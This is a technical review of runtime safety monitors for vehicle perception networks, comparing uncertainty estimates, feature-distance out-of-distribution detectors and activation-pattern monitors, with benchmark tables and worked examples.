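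Other results are more encouraging. Christensen, Dahl and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Uncertainty Quantification and Entanglement in Image Segmentation*, tested 19 combinations of methods on three sets of medical images. For most combinations and tasks, the uncertainty component that theory recommends for the task performed better, and ensembles of ordinary softmax networks did well throughout. Yet the supposedly aleatoric half of a combination still affected how well it detected OOD images. *Credal Concept Bottleneck Models for Epistemic-Aleatoric Uncertainty Decomposition* (2026) describes a model built to keep aleatoric and epistemic uncertainty separate. Its aleatoric estimates correlated with disagreement between human annotators at 0.74 to 0.79, compared with 0.36 for the best baseline. The data were restaurant reviews, so these results don't show whether the design helps with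 camera images.

A monitor meant to catch errors can raise an alarm based on the total uncertainty, because either source of uncertainty can lead to a wrong output. The separate parts are more useful afterwards, as a hint to engineers about where to look for the cause.

### Evidential networks

Running five or ten networks is often too slow for a vehicle, so researchers have looked for ways to get a similar estimate from a single run. An evidential network outputs an amount of evidence for each class, e_c, which is zero or more. From this it computes

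α_c = e_c + 1, S = α_1 + … + α_C, p_c = α_c / S, u = C / S

where p_c is the probability of class c and u is the epistemic uncertainty, also called vacuity. The α values describe a Dirichlet distribution, which is a probability distribution over possible lists of class shares.

With three classes and no evidence, S is 3, each class has a probability of one third, and u is 1. With evidence of 9 for every class, S is 30 and u drops to 0.1, which means the image is ambiguous but familiar. The probabilities are still one third each, so a single softmax output could not distinguish this case from the first. Evidence of 27 for car alone gives car a probability of 93% and also a u of 0.1.

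The method needs no extra runs, but it does need retraining with a special loss. It is doubtful that u then measures what it is named for, because training images have no labels for how much evidence they should receive. A common version of the loss contains the term p_c(1 − p_c) / (S + 1), which falls as S rises, so training can lower the loss on any image by raising the total evidence, even when few similar images exist. Another term limits the evidence for wrong classes, and developers choose its weight. *Conformal Fusion Under Missing Modalities* (2026) cites a 2022 result that models with different epistemic estimates can reach identical training losses. The value of u therefore depends partly on settings unrelated to the data.

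Evidential networks can also be overconfident on inputs far from the training data. Prior networks address this by training on sample OOD images, which helps only if those images resemble what the vehicle later encounters. Posterior networks instead estimate the density of the training images in feature space and assign little evidence where it is low. *Variational Inference for Evidential Deep Learning* (2026) caps the evidence the network can assign.

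### How the methods compare on photographs

*probly* (Hofman, Damke and colleagues, 2026) tested 23 methods in a common framework. It measured how well a score finds errors by rejecting the most uncertain images first and averaging the accuracy on the remaining images over all rejection rates. For OOD detection, it used AUROC, for which guessing gives 0.5. The OOD figures below use images that differ strongly from the training images.

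| Method | ImageNet, errors | ImageNet, OOD | CIFAR-10, errors | CIFAR-10, OOD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single network | 0.927 | 0.779 | 0.993 | 0.912 |
| Temperature scaling | 0.914 | 0.803 | 0.994 | 0.919 |
| Monte Carlo dropout | 0.921 | 0.780 | 0.990 | 0.894 |
| Deep ensemble | 0.935 | 0.820 | 0.997 | 0.928 |
| Evidential network | 0.907 | 0.743 | 0.987 | 0.890 |
| Posterior network | 0.879 | 0.564 | 0.989 | 0.887 |

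An ensemble is only slightly better than a single network at finding errors. Even this small lead overstates its value as a monitor, because averaging several networks also makes the predictions more accurate. The ensemble's advantage is larger for detecting OOD images, but training it on ImageNet takes about 25 hours, compared with 3 for a single network.

The ensemble's gain over a single network nearly disappears when the new classes look like the old ones. On such images, the ImageNet ensemble scored 0.783 and the single network 0.777. A scooter among cars and bicycles is closer to this case than to the strongly different images in the table. The credal wrapper, which uses the same trained networks but records the lowest and highest probability that any member gives each class, scored slightly higher, at 0.800.

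Dropout performed about as well as the single network on ImageNet and worse on CIFAR-10, and the two evidential designs were worse on both. These results contrast with the survey by Gillis and Trappenberg, who rate evidential methods medium to high for OOD detection. They base this rating mainly on the 2020 paper that introduced posterior networks. Hofman and colleagues tested posterior networks on 1,000 classes, where the networks did little better than guessing. The weight used to suppress wrong evidence also differed, from 0.01 on ImageNet to 1 on CIFAR-10, so a team cannot simply copy the settings from one task to another.

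The choice of method should depend on the task, as sub-ensembles show. On CIFAR-10, one sub-ensemble scored 0.994 at detecting errors, about the same as the single network, but its AUROC for detecting OOD images was 0.498, no better than guessing. That would happen if the separately trained last layers had become almost identical, because their disagreement would then carry no information.

### Uncertainty for every pixel

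Semantic segmentation assigns a class to each pixel, so the network produces a softmax output for each pixel. The entropies of these outputs form a map the same size as the image, which shows where the predictions are uncertain. For a street scene of 2,048 by 1,024 pixels, the map contains about two million scores.

*A Critical Synthesis of Uncertainty Quantification and Foundation Models for Semantic Segmentation* (Landgraf, Hinz and Ulrich, 2026) compares five such maps on Cityscapes. The networks used the image encoder of SAM2, a large pretrained segmentation model. They were trained on clear images and tested on both clear images and versions with artificial rain and fog. The methods included dropout, a sub-ensemble, an evidential network and test-time augmentation, which runs the network on flipped and rescaled copies of the image and averages the results. A pixel counted as uncertain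 if its entropy was above the median for its image. The table gives the share of wrongly labelled pixels that were uncertain by this rule, and the expected calibration error, for clear, rainy and foggy images.

| Method | Time per image | Wrong pixels marked uncertain | Calibration error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single network | 59 ms | 76%, 81%, 80% | 1.0%, 5.1%, 3.1% |
| Evidential network | 73 ms | 51%, 75%, 67% | 5.0%, 12.2%, 14.3% |
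| Test-time augmentation | 203 ms | 81%, 84%, 77% | 1.8%, 0.8%, 7.5% |
| Sub-ensemble, 10 copies | 315 ms | 92%, 83%, 89% | 0.7%, 7.1%, 4.8% |
| Monte Carlo dropout, 10 runs | 656 ms | 80%, 78%, 81% | 1.3%, 5.3%, 5.7% |

No method was best in all three conditions. The sub-ensemble found the most errors in clear weather and fog, but in rain it was less well calibrated than the single network. Test-time augmentation had the lowest calibration error in rain but one of the highest in fog. A team could not have predicted either result from tests on clear images alone.

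The percentages also make the method look better than it is. The median rule marks about half of all pixels as uncertain, so random uncertainty values would catch about half of the errors. Errors also rose sharply in bad weather, and the single network's mean intersection over union (the overlap between predicted and true regions, averaged over classes) fell from 77% to 47% in rain. A detection rate of 81% in rain therefore leaves far more wrong pixels unmarked than a similar rate in clear weather.

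Speed also limits the choice, because only the single network and the evidential network could process ten images a second, even on a powerful data-centre processor. The evidential network found the fewest errors in every condition, but it was better calibrated than the single network on indoor scenes, with a calibration error of 7% against 17%, although it labelled fewer pixels correctly.

To raise one alarm for a whole image, the monitor has to reduce the uncertainty map to a single number. Averaging over all pixels gives ordinary images with large objects a high score, because uncertainty is concentrated along object edges. In the medical-image experiments, Christensen and colleagues found that large lung nodules could look OOD for this reason, so they divided the uncertainty by the length of the borders between regions. A vehicle might instead average only over the pixels in its own lane,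 so that it does not brake because of uncertainty about a distant building.

### Uncertainty for boxes, and objects without one

An object detector can be wrong about the class, the position, or both. Class confidence does not cover the position, so some detectors also output a standard deviation σ for each coordinate of the box. If μ is the predicted coordinate and t the true one, a common training loss is

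( t − μ )² / ( 2σ² ) + ½ log σ²

A large σ reduces the penalty for an error but adds to the second term, so the loss is lowest when σ matches the typical size of the error. For an ensemble, the total variance of a coordinate is the average of the members' σ² plus the variance of their μ. Suppose two members place the bottom edge of the scooter's box at pixel rows 500 and 510, with standard deviations of 3 and 4. The aleatoric part is (9 + 16) / 2 = 12.5 and the epistemic part is 25. The total variance is 37.5, so the standard deviation is about 6 pixels.

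Six pixels can matter a great deal if the vehicle estimates distance from the bottom edge of the box. For a camera 1.5 metres above a flat road, with a focal length of 1,000 pixels, an edge 30 pixels below the horizon means a distance of 50 metres, while an edge 24 pixels below means 62.5 metres. The predicted σ is least dependable on OOD inputs, where it is most important for monitoring. *Position* cites a 2022 finding that aleatoric estimates are unreliable on these inputs, with some models giving the same variance for every input.

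When ensembles or dropout are used for object detection, each run produces its own list of boxes. The monitor must match the boxes that belong to the same object, usually by their overlap, before it can average them. A poor match can combine two neighbouring pedestrians into one box with a large but meaningless variance.

A missed object has no box to score, but other outputs may still contain evidence of it. If a detector misses a scooter, for example, it may have produced a box with a confidence of 0.3, which the system discarded at its cutoff of 0.5. In an ensemble, one member may have detected the scooter when the others didn't. A segmentation network assigns a class to every pixel, so a monitor can compute the entropy of the scooter's pixels even if the network labels them as road. A monitor can use each of these signals as a warning, but they all fail if every network confidently classifies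 the scooter as background.

The remaining option is to use the activations in the detector's inner layers. Schotschneider and colleagues describe a monitor by Yatbaz and colleagues (2024) that uses these activations to predict missed objects in two lidar-based detectors, without needing a box. The monitor predicted misses better from earlier layers than from the final layer.

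## Measuring distance from the training inputs

Instead of relying on the network's confidence, a monitor can measure how far a new input lies from the inputs the network trained on. The basic score is the distance to the closest one:

u(x) = min d(x, x′) over all training inputs x′

where d is some measure of distance. Hirschfeld, Swanson and colleagues (2020), in *Uncertainty Quantification using Neural Networks for Molecular Property Prediction*, use this definition for molecules. They warn that a single odd training example can distort it, because everything near that example then counts as familiar, so they average the distances to the eight nearest examples instead. The basic score is also zero for every training input, including any that the network gets wrong.

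A large distance from the training inputs is a sign of error only if nearby inputs usually have the same correct answer. For images, whether they do depends heavily on the choice of distance function d.

### Why pixel distance fails

The simplest choice is to treat an image as a list of pixel values and take the ordinary (Euclidean) distance between two lists. Brightening all 76,800 values of a 160 by 160 colour crop by 10, on a scale from 0 to 255, moves the image by 10 × √76,800, or about 2,771. Adding a distant pedestrian in a patch of 20 by 20 pixels, with values that differ from the road's by 60, moves it by 60 × √1,200, or about 2,078. A slightly brighter street therefore counts as less familiar than a street with an extra person in it. *Towards a Framework for Deep Learning Certification in Safety-Critical Applications* (2024) argues more generally that a useful distance between inputs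 has to capture differences in meaning, and that such a distance is hard to define.

A monitor also can't accept only the images that lie between training images, because almost no new image does. An image lies between training images if it is inside their convex hull, the smallest convex shape that contains them all. For points on a page, this is the area inside a rubber band stretched around them. If there are fewer training images than pixel values in each image, the hull is flat, like a sheet of paper in a room, and *Modeling Generalization in Machine Learning* (2020) notes that a new point will almost never lie on it.

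More data doesn't solve the problem, because in high dimensions nearly all the volume of a shape is close to its surface. The outermost 5% of a disc's radius holds about 10% of its area, but the outermost 5% of a 100-dimensional ball's radius holds 99.4% of its volume. New points therefore tend to fall just outside the convex hull of the old ones. *Learning in High Dimension Always Amounts to Extrapolation* (Balestriero, Pesenti and LeCun, 2021) concludes that above about 100 dimensions, a new sample almost surely falls outside the hull. *Deep Learning Generalization and the Convex Hull of Training Sets* (2021) reports that the CIFAR-10 test images lie outside the hull of the training images by up to about 27% of its diameter. Extrapolation also occurs in feature space, and *Over-parameterization* (2022) reports a substantial amount even with 64 dimensions. A monitor therefore needs to measure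 how far an image is from the training images.

### Nearest neighbours in feature space

Feature vectors are a better basis for distance, because training tends to bring images of the same class together and to remove irrelevant differences such as a small change in brightness. Sun, Ming and colleagues (2022), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection with Deep Nearest Neighbors*, run every training image through the finished network once, take the feature vectors from the layer just before the output, scale each to length 1 and store them. The monitor does the same with a new image to get a vector z, and its score is

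u(x) = ‖ z − z_(k) ‖

where z_(k) is the k-th nearest stored vector. Using the k-th neighbour instead of the nearest makes the score less sensitive to odd training examples. Sun and colleagues used k = 50 for CIFAR-10 and k = 1,000 for ImageNet.

Two vectors of length 1 at an angle θ are a distance of 2 sin(θ/2) apart. Suppose the 50th-nearest neighbour of a correctly labelled car is almost always within 23 degrees, a distance of 0.4. Suppose the scooter's is 60 degrees away, a distance of 1.0. A threshold of 0.5 then rejects the scooter.

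Researchers usually compare such scores by setting a threshold that accepts 95% of familiar images and measuring the miss rate, which is the share of OOD images that the monitor also accepts. In one ImageNet experiment, leaving out the scaling step raised the miss rate by 61 percentage points. Familiar images tended to have longer feature vectors than unfamiliar ones, so two familiar vectors could be far apart even when they pointed in nearly the same direction.

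The main drawback is memory. ImageNet has about 1.28 million training images, and storing 2,048 numbers for each takes about 10 gigabytes. But when Sun and colleagues kept the numbers for a random 1% of the images and reduced k from 1,000 to 10, the average miss rate barely changed, from 54.7% to 54.3%. Softmax confidence had a miss rate of 67.0% on the same network.

### Mahalanobis distance

Euclidean distance weights all directions equally, although features vary more in some directions than in others. The Mahalanobis distance accounts for this by measuring in standard deviations. Suppose the feature vectors of cars have two values and are centred on (0, 0), with a standard deviation of 2 along the first axis and 1 along the second. The point (4, 0) is farther from the centre than (0, 3) in Euclidean distance, but its Mahalanobis distance is 2, while that of (0, 3) is 3.

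Fitting it to a trained classifier takes four steps:

1. Run the training images through the network and collect their feature vectors φ(x).
2. Average the vectors of each class c to get a class mean μ_c.
3. Subtract from each vector the mean of its class, and compute a single covariance matrix Σ from all these differences. The matrix records how much each feature varies and which features vary together.
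4. Invert Σ, and store the inverse and the class means.

The score is the distance to the nearest class mean:

u(x) = min over c of √( (φ(x) − μ_c)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (φ(x) − μ_c) )

In the example, Σ has 4 and 1 on its diagonal and zeros elsewhere, so the distances are √(16/4) = 2 and √(9/1) = 3. Many papers leave out the square root, which changes the numbers but not their ranking.

The method assumes that each class forms an ellipsoidal cloud and that these clouds share the same shape and orientation. *Mahalanobis++* (Müller and Hein, 2025) tested how well this holds for 44 ImageNet classifiers. In many of them, the lengths of the feature vectors varied far more than the assumption allows, both within and between classes. Images with short feature vectors got low distance scores whether or not they resembled the training images. Plain black or single-colour images often produce short vectors, so the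 monitor may accept the output of a camera with a covered lens.

To fix this, they scale every feature vector to length 1 before fitting and scoring, as Sun and colleagues do for nearest neighbours. Scaling reduced the miss rate for 41 of the 44 networks and lowered the average from 42.5% to 34.9%. Without scaling, a classifier built on CLIP, a model pretrained on images and their captions, accepted at least 10% of the images in 14 of 17 sets of simple synthetic images. With scaling, it accepted less than 10% of every set. Two of the three networks that didn't improve came from a training recipe that already controlled the lengths of the feature vectors.

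Müller and Hein also tested the relative Mahalanobis distance, which subtracts the distance to a single cloud fitted to all classes together. It is meant to detect new objects that look much like known ones. Without scaling, it was slightly better than the standard version, at 41.8%, but with scaling it was worse, at 38.9%.

Sun and colleagues found that nearest neighbours performed far better than Mahalanobis distance on ImageNet, while Müller and Hein found that Mahalanobis distance performed better on average, even without scaling. The training method seems to matter more than the choice of distance. On one ResNet-50, a widely used image classifier, the unscaled Mahalanobis score missed 49.5% of OOD images and nearest neighbours missed 67.8%. On another ResNet-50, trained with a loss that pulls images of the same class together, Mahalanobis missed 95.5% and nearest neighbours missed 47.0%.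 A team therefore has to compare both distances on its own network.

### Density models and the cost of each score

A density model estimates how common feature vectors are in each region and gives a high score where they are rare. The usual choice is a mixture of Gaussians, or bell-shaped clouds, with one per class:

p(φ) = π_1 N(φ; μ_1, Σ_1) + … + π_C N(φ; μ_C, Σ_C), and u(x) = −log p(φ(x))

where π_c is the share of training images in class c, and N is the Gaussian density with the given mean and covariance. If all classes are equally common and share the same Σ, and one class dominates the sum, the score is half the squared Mahalanobis distance plus a constant. The gain in flexibility comes from giving each class its own covariance matrix.

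Epistemic uncertainty is the kind that more data would reduce. *Deep Deterministic Uncertainty* (2021) proposes measuring it by density, because adding an unfamiliar input to the training set increases the density around that input and so lowers its uncertainty score.

Estimating a separate covariance matrix for each class takes a lot of data. ImageNet has about 1,300 images per class, and a 2,048 by 2,048 covariance matrix computed from so few images has no inverse, so the density is undefined without some correction. Müller and Hein report that nobody has yet made Gaussian mixtures work well on ImageNet networks without changing the training.

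Some clusters have shapes that no ellipsoid fits. *Combining Statistical Depth and Fermat Distance for Uncertainty Quantification* (Nguyen, Gamboa and colleagues, 2024) shows this with two interlocking crescents. It measures distance along paths that hop between training points, and raises the length of each hop to a power. With a power of 3, one hop of length 2 counts as 8, but two hops of length 1 count as only 2 in total, so the shortest paths follow the crescents. The score then depends on how many pairs of training points are farther from each other than either is from the new point. With 1,000 images in a class, this requires checking about 500,000 pairs per class, although keeping only a few representative points reduces the work.

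The table shows rough costs for ImageNet, with 1,000 classes, 2,048 features and four bytes per number.

| Score | What the monitor stores | Memory | Multiplications per image |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nearest neighbours, all images | 1.28 million vectors | 10 GB | 2.6 billion |
| Nearest neighbours, 1% of images | 12,800 vectors | 0.1 GB | 26 million |
| Mahalanobis distance | 1,000 means, one matrix | 0.025 GB | 6 million |
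| Gaussian mixture | 1,000 means, 1,000 matrices | 17 GB | 4 billion |

Running times also depend on the software. Using a library optimised for neighbour search, Sun and colleagues measured 10.3 milliseconds per image for a full nearest-neighbour search, including the network itself, and 35.8 for Mahalanobis distance. Mahalanobis distance needs far fewer multiplications, however, if the monitor transforms each vector only once. With 1% of the vectors, the neighbour search added no measurable time to the network's 7.0 milliseconds.

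### Features from large pretrained networks

How well a distance score works depends on the network's features, and networks pretrained on large image collections tend to have better features. The table gives average miss rates over five OOD datasets for some of the classifiers that Müller and Hein tested. "Scaled" means that all feature vectors had length 1. ImageNet-21k is a larger collection with many more classes than the usual 1,000.

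| Network | Softmax confidence | Nearest neighbours | Mahalanobis | Mahalanobis, scaled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ConvNeXt-B, ImageNet only | 61.4% | 58.7% | 54.2% | 44.6% |
| ConvNeXt-B, pretrained on ImageNet-21k | 41.7% | 37.2% | 33.6% | 24.3% |
| SwinV2-B, pretrained on ImageNet-21k | 43.4% | 40.0% | 41.6% | 26.7% |
| ViT-B, pretrained with CLIP | 42.2% | 35.6% | 43.2% | 28.1% |
| ViT, pretrained with SigLIP | 45.5% | 28.7% | 28.8% | 24.5% |
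| EVA02-L | 27.0% | 25.8% | 19.7% | 17.7% |
| Average of all 44 networks | 52.7% | 48.9% | 42.5% | 34.9% |

Pretraining cut ConvNeXt-B's miss rate by about 20 points with the same architecture and score. Part of this gain may come from the test itself, because the huge pretraining collection may include objects that count as new in the test. Even the best network in the table accepted more than one in six OOD images.

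High accuracy doesn't guarantee useful distances. In one study, SwinV2-B correctly classified 87.1% of ImageNet test images, compared with 84.5% for a vision transformer. But on NINCO, an OOD dataset checked to exclude images of known classes, the unscaled Mahalanobis score missed 58.2% of images with SwinV2-B and 31.3% with the vision transformer. Scaling reduced the miss rate for SwinV2-B to 31.3%.

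A team could also run a large pretrained network alongside its own and use it only for the monitor. This would give better features for recognising unfamiliar objects, but it would require running a second network on every image. The distance would also contain no information about how the deployed network processes the image, so it could not reveal that network's own weaknesses.

The distance also depends on which layer the features come from. Early versions of the Mahalanobis score combined several layers, but most researchers now use the one just before the output. An object detector needs a separate feature vector for each box, because a scooter that fills a small part of the image would hardly change a vector for the whole scene.

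### Feature collapse

All these scores fail if the network gives an unfamiliar input nearly the same features as a familiar one. Researchers call this feature collapse. Suppose every input has two properties, and the first alone is enough to separate cars from pedestrians. The network may learn to discard the second. A training car with the values (1.0, 0.2) and a scooter with the values (1.1, 9.0) would then have almost identical features, 1.0 and 1.1, even though the inputs are far apart. *A provable control of sensitivity of neural networks through a direct parameterization* (2024) notes that detection from the features is impossible in principle where the features of familiar and unfamiliar inputs overlap. In the study by Li and colleagues, for example, the network's features for dogs overlapped with those for cats.

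Long training can make the problem worse through neural collapse, in which the features of each class shrink towards a single point after the network stops making errors on the training set. *Probabilistic Skip Connections for Deterministic Uncertainty Quantification in Deep Neural Networks* (2025) links neural collapse to the problem and proposes a way to get distance-based uncertainty from a classifier without retraining it.

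Test accuracy doesn't reveal feature collapse. *Latent Discriminant deterministic Uncertainty* (2022) compares two small networks with the same accuracy, only one of which has collapsed features. The certification framework from 2024 suggests checking for collapse directly by withholding part of the training data and testing whether it collapses onto the rest. For example, a team could leave out all motorcycles, train the network, and see whether motorcycles get higher distance scores than new images of the known classes. Passing would be good evidence that the network can distinguish motorcycles from the known classes, but weaker evidence that it can do the same for scooters.

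### Building distance awareness into the network

*Simple and Principled Uncertainty Estimation with Deterministic Deep Learning via Distance Awareness* (Liu, Lin and colleagues, 2020) calls a network distance aware if an uncertainty measure computed from its output rises with the input's distance from the training data. Ordinary classifiers lack this property because their confidence depends on the input's distance from the boundary between classes.

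Their method, the spectral-normalized neural Gaussian process or SNGP, makes two changes to the network. One limits how much its inner layers can distort distances. Many networks consist of residual blocks, each of which adds a correction g to its input, so h(x) = x + g(x). If g never increases a distance by more than a factor α, with α below 1, then after L blocks two inputs at distance d have features at a distance between

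(1 − α)^L · d and (1 + α)^L · d

The lower limit rules out complete collapse, and the upper limit stops tiny changes in the input from having huge effects. Spectral normalisation enforces α by measuring how much each weight matrix can stretch a vector after each training step, and scaling the matrix down if the factor is too large.

The other change replaces the output layer with an approximate Gaussian process, a statistical model whose variance grows with distance from the training features. For example, with one noise-free training point, the variance at distance r is 1 − exp(−r²), which is 0 at the point, 0.63 at a distance of 1 and 0.98 at a distance of 2. SNGP approximates this behaviour with 1,024 random cosine functions of the feature vector. It then averages the softmax output over the likely range of logits, so a large variance lowers the confidence.

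Liu and colleagues trained SNGP on CIFAR-10 and used CIFAR-100 images as the unfamiliar inputs. They measured detection by the area under the precision-recall curve, where 1 is perfect. An ordinary network scored 0.835, an ensemble of ten scored 0.888, and SNGP scored 0.905. SNGP was almost as accurate as the ordinary network. It took 6.3 milliseconds per image, compared with 3.9 for the ordinary network and 38.1 for the ensemble. Most of the gain in detection came from the new output layer, which reached 0.887 alone, while spectral normalisation alone reached 0.859.

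There are doubts about the theory behind spectral normalisation. With α = 0.5 and ten blocks, the limits are about 0.001 and 58 times the original distance, which allows near-collapse. *Can convolutional ResNets approximately preserve input distances?* (2021) points out that the argument doesn't cover the architectures people use in practice, and that looser limits, with factors above 1, usually work better. The lower limit then no longer holds. *Discriminant Distance-Aware Representation on Deterministic Uncertainty Quantification Methods* (2024) adds that tight limits on stretching make features cluster around their mean, which could increase collapse. This objection seems weaker, because shrinking all distances equally does no harm if the threshold shrinks too. The clustering matters only if unfamiliar inputs move closer to familiar ones, relative to the spread of the familiar ones.

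*ContraMap* (Le and Zhi, 2026) found that SNGP could still be confident far from the data on simple two-dimensional problems. It adds an "uncertain" class and trains it on random points spread over the whole space, so the probability of that class rises where real data are sparse. This works well for maps of a robot's surroundings, which have only two or three dimensions. Random points can't cover the space of images in the same way, because almost all of them would look like noise.

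### Simple image statistics

A monitor that doesn't use the network's features is immune to feature collapse. Torens, Jünger and colleagues (2025), in *Runtime monitoring of operational design domain to safeguard machine learning components*, built one for a drone that looks for people on a landing site. It reduces each camera image to the four statistics that the runway monitor also uses, each a number between 0 and 1:

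- **Brightness** is the average grey level divided by 255.
- **Saturation** is the average strength of colour, also divided by 255.
- **Entropy** is the entropy of the shares of pixels at each grey level, divided by its maximum of 8 bits.
- **Edge amount** is the share of pixels with a value of at least 25 after a Laplace filter, which highlights sudden changes in brightness.

The team computes each number for all training images and fits a beta distribution, a flexible curve for values between 0 and 1, to its values. It then picks extreme quantiles as limits, such as the lowest and highest 1%. At runtime, the monitor raises an alarm if any of the four numbers is outside its limits. The monitor needs to store only eight limits, and an engineer can see which property caused an alarm.

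Torens and colleagues also propose using the Mahalanobis distance over all four numbers, because separate limits miss unusual combinations. For example, if entropy and edge amount had a correlation of 0.9, an image one standard deviation above average on both would have a Mahalanobis distance of 1.0. An image one standard deviation above average on entropy and one below on edge amount would have a distance of 4.5.

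One of the twelve test flights simulated a faulty camera with three layers of transparent tape over the lens. Brightness, saturation and entropy hardly changed. Edge amount stayed at or below 0.01 on the taped flight and at or above 0.1 on the comparison flights, so it separated them perfectly. The result is encouraging for detecting strong blur, but it covers only one kind of fault.

The results for the runway detector are less encouraging. Dario and colleagues used the same four statistics, with limits set from 22 training runways, and tested them on 79 others. With light noise, the network was wrong on 32% of the images, and the monitor rejected all of those but also nearly all the rest, 99.8% of images in total. With medium frosted-glass blur, the monitor rejected 16% of the images the network got wrong and 22% of those it got right, which is worse than choosing at random.

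The monitor rejected 19% of the uncorrupted images, although limits at the outer 1% on each side of all four statistics would reject at most 8% of the training images. The new runways evidently looked different enough to trigger many alarms. The network was wrong on 21% of the rejected images and 20% of all images, so rejecting the same number of images at random would have caught almost as many errors.

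## Comparing activation patterns with those seen in training

A distance score compares feature vectors value by value, whereas a pattern monitor keeps only one bit per neuron, 1 for on and 0 for off, and checks whether the network produced the same combination on the training data. Cheng, Nührenberg and Yasuoka proposed this design in the 2018 paper that the scooter example comes from.

### Recording and storing the patterns

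A team builds the monitor after training and leaves the network unchanged. There are four steps:

1. Choose a ReLU layer close to the output, where neurons respond to higher-level features.
2. Run all the training images through the network again. Whenever the network labels an image correctly, add the layer's activation pattern to the set for that class.
3. Enlarge each set with every pattern whose Hamming distance from a recorded one is at most γ. The Hamming distance is the number of positions at which two patterns differ.
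4. In operation, look up each new pattern in the set for the predicted class, and raise an alarm if it is not there.

This amounts to computing the score

u(x) = min H( pat(x), p ) over all recorded patterns p of the predicted class

where pat(x) is the activation pattern of input x and H is the Hamming distance, with γ as the threshold. Because each class has its own set, a scooter labelled "car" triggers an alarm if its pattern is common among bicycles but absent among cars.

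If a layer has three neurons and a class has a single recorded pattern, 001, enlarging the set by one bit flip adds 101, 011 and 000. Enlarging it by two flips also adds 111, 100 and 010. The monitor then accepts seven of the eight possible patterns, so it would miss almost every pattern not recorded in training.

In real layers, the set covers a far smaller share of the possible patterns. The network that Cheng and colleagues tested on MNIST, a standard set of handwritten digits, has 40 neurons in its last hidden layer, which allows about 1.1 trillion patterns. MNIST has about 6,000 training images per digit, so each digit's set starts with at most about 6,000 patterns. Adding every pattern that differs from one of these in one or two neurons contributes at most 820 more per original pattern (40 at distance one and 780 at distance two). The enlarged set then holds at most about five million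 patterns, fewer than one in 200,000 of those possible.

A plain list of five million patterns would be slow to search, so Cheng and colleagues store each set as a binary decision diagram, a graph of yes-or-no checks that merges identical branches. For the four patterns in the example, the diagram starts with neuron 1:

- If neuron 1 is off, the diagram accepts the pattern if neuron 2 is off too, and otherwise checks neuron 3.
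- If neuron 1 is on, the diagram rejects the pattern if neuron 2 is on too, and otherwise checks neuron 3.

Both routes end in the same check, which accepts the pattern only if neuron 3 is on, so the diagram stores that check once. A lookup takes at most one step per neuron, however many patterns the set contains. Enlarging the set also takes little computation. Making the diagram ignore neuron 1 turns 001 into "any value, 0, 1". Doing this separately for each neuron and merging the results adds every pattern that differs from a stored one in a single neuron.

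The size of a diagram depends on the order in which it checks the neurons. Finding the best order is NP-complete, so developers use rules of thumb, and the practical limit is around 200 neurons. For wider layers, Cheng and colleagues monitor only the neurons that most affect the class in question. They measure a neuron's effect by the derivative of the class's logit with respect to the neuron's value. In the last hidden layer, this derivative is the weight that connects the neuron to the logit.

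In their 2023 tutorial, Cheng, Luttenberger and Yan describe a method by Olber and colleagues that uses graphics processors to get around the limit. It stores all patterns in one large array and compares a new pattern with all of them in parallel. It also handles convolutional layers, by pooling each channel to a single value and setting the on-off threshold at a percentile instead of zero. This is a nearest-neighbour search that uses bits instead of full numbers. For ImageNet's 1.28 million training images and 2,048 features, the patterns would take about 0.33 gigabytes, compared with 10 for the full feature vectors.

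### What enlarging the sets costs

On MNIST, the network mislabelled 1.19% of the validation images. Cheng and colleagues report how often the monitor raised an alarm and how often an alarm coincided with an error. The share of errors caught follows from these figures:

share of errors caught = share of images with an alarm × share of alarms that were errors / error rate

Without enlargement, this is 0.0766 × 0.1070 / 0.0119, or 69%.

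| Enlargement γ | Images with an alarm | Alarms that were errors | Errors caught |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 7.66% | 10.70% | 69% |
| 1 | 2.01% | 21.89% | 37% |
| 2 | 0.6% | 31.66% | 16% |

The network makes 119 errors on a set of 10,000 images. The monitor catches 82 of them at γ = 0, 44 at γ = 1 and 19 at γ = 2, while false alarms fall from 684 to 157 to 41. At γ = 2, an output that triggers an alarm is about 27 times as likely to be wrong as an average output, but the monitor misses 100 of the 119 errors.

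Cheng and colleagues recommend increasing γ on held-out labelled images until an alarm is likely to mean an error. That rule is designed to make a high share of alarms correspond to real errors, but it doesn't account for the errors that the monitor stops catching as γ increases. For a safety monitor on this network, γ = 0 (no enlargement) looks like the better choice, provided the system can tolerate an alarm on one image in thirteen.

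The trade-off was much better on German traffic signs, a benchmark with 43 classes. Cheng and colleagues built a monitor for the stop sign only, using a quarter of the 84 neurons in the last hidden layer. Raising γ from 0 to 3 cut alarms from 32.92% to 4.58% of images and increased the share of alarms that were real errors from 10.13% to 54.54%. These percentages fit a set of 240 images, with 8 errors among 79 alarms at γ = 0 and 6 errors among 11 alarms at γ = 3. If so, raising γ removed 66 false alarms and lost only two real ones. Eight errors are too few to support a general conclusion. The network's error rate of 3.27% covers all 43 signs, so it can't be used to calculate what share of the stop-sign errors the monitor caught.

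A team can also track the alarms across a fleet of vehicles. If unseen patterns become frequent, the roads have probably changed since the team collected its training data, and the network may need an update.

### Storing ranges of values

An on-off pattern ignores how strongly a neuron responds. *Outside the Box* (Henzinger, Lukina and Schilling, 2019) gives an example with two classes and a monitored layer of two neurons. For class A, the training values range from 0.30 to 0.52 on the first neuron and from 0.45 to 0.51 on the second. For class B, they range from 0 to 0.04 and from 0.27 to 0.39. All training inputs of class A have the pattern 11 (both neurons on), but so do two of the five in class B, because a value of 0.02 counts as on. An input with the values (5, 5) also has this pattern, so an on-off monitor would accept it under either label, although it is far from all the training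 data.

Henzinger and colleagues therefore store the lowest and highest value of each neuron. These limits form a rectangle for two neurons and a higher-dimensional box for more. The monitor accepts an output if the feature vector is inside a box of the predicted class, so it rejects (5, 5) for both classes. A box needs two numbers per neuron however large the training set is, and the method works with any activation function.

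A single box can enclose a lot of empty space. If the cars in the training set form two separate groups, such as front views and side views, one box around both also covers the space between them. Henzinger and colleagues therefore split each class into clusters and draw a box around each cluster. They keep adding clusters until another one brings little improvement.

They also compared their box monitor with a pattern monitor built from binary decision diagrams. The diagrams ran out of memory, at 8 gigabytes, on a layer of 84 neurons. On MNIST, the box monitor checked 10,000 images across four layers in 2 seconds, while the pattern monitor took 17 seconds for one layer. Constructing the boxes took 8 seconds, plus about 159 seconds for clustering, and constructing the diagrams took 48 seconds.

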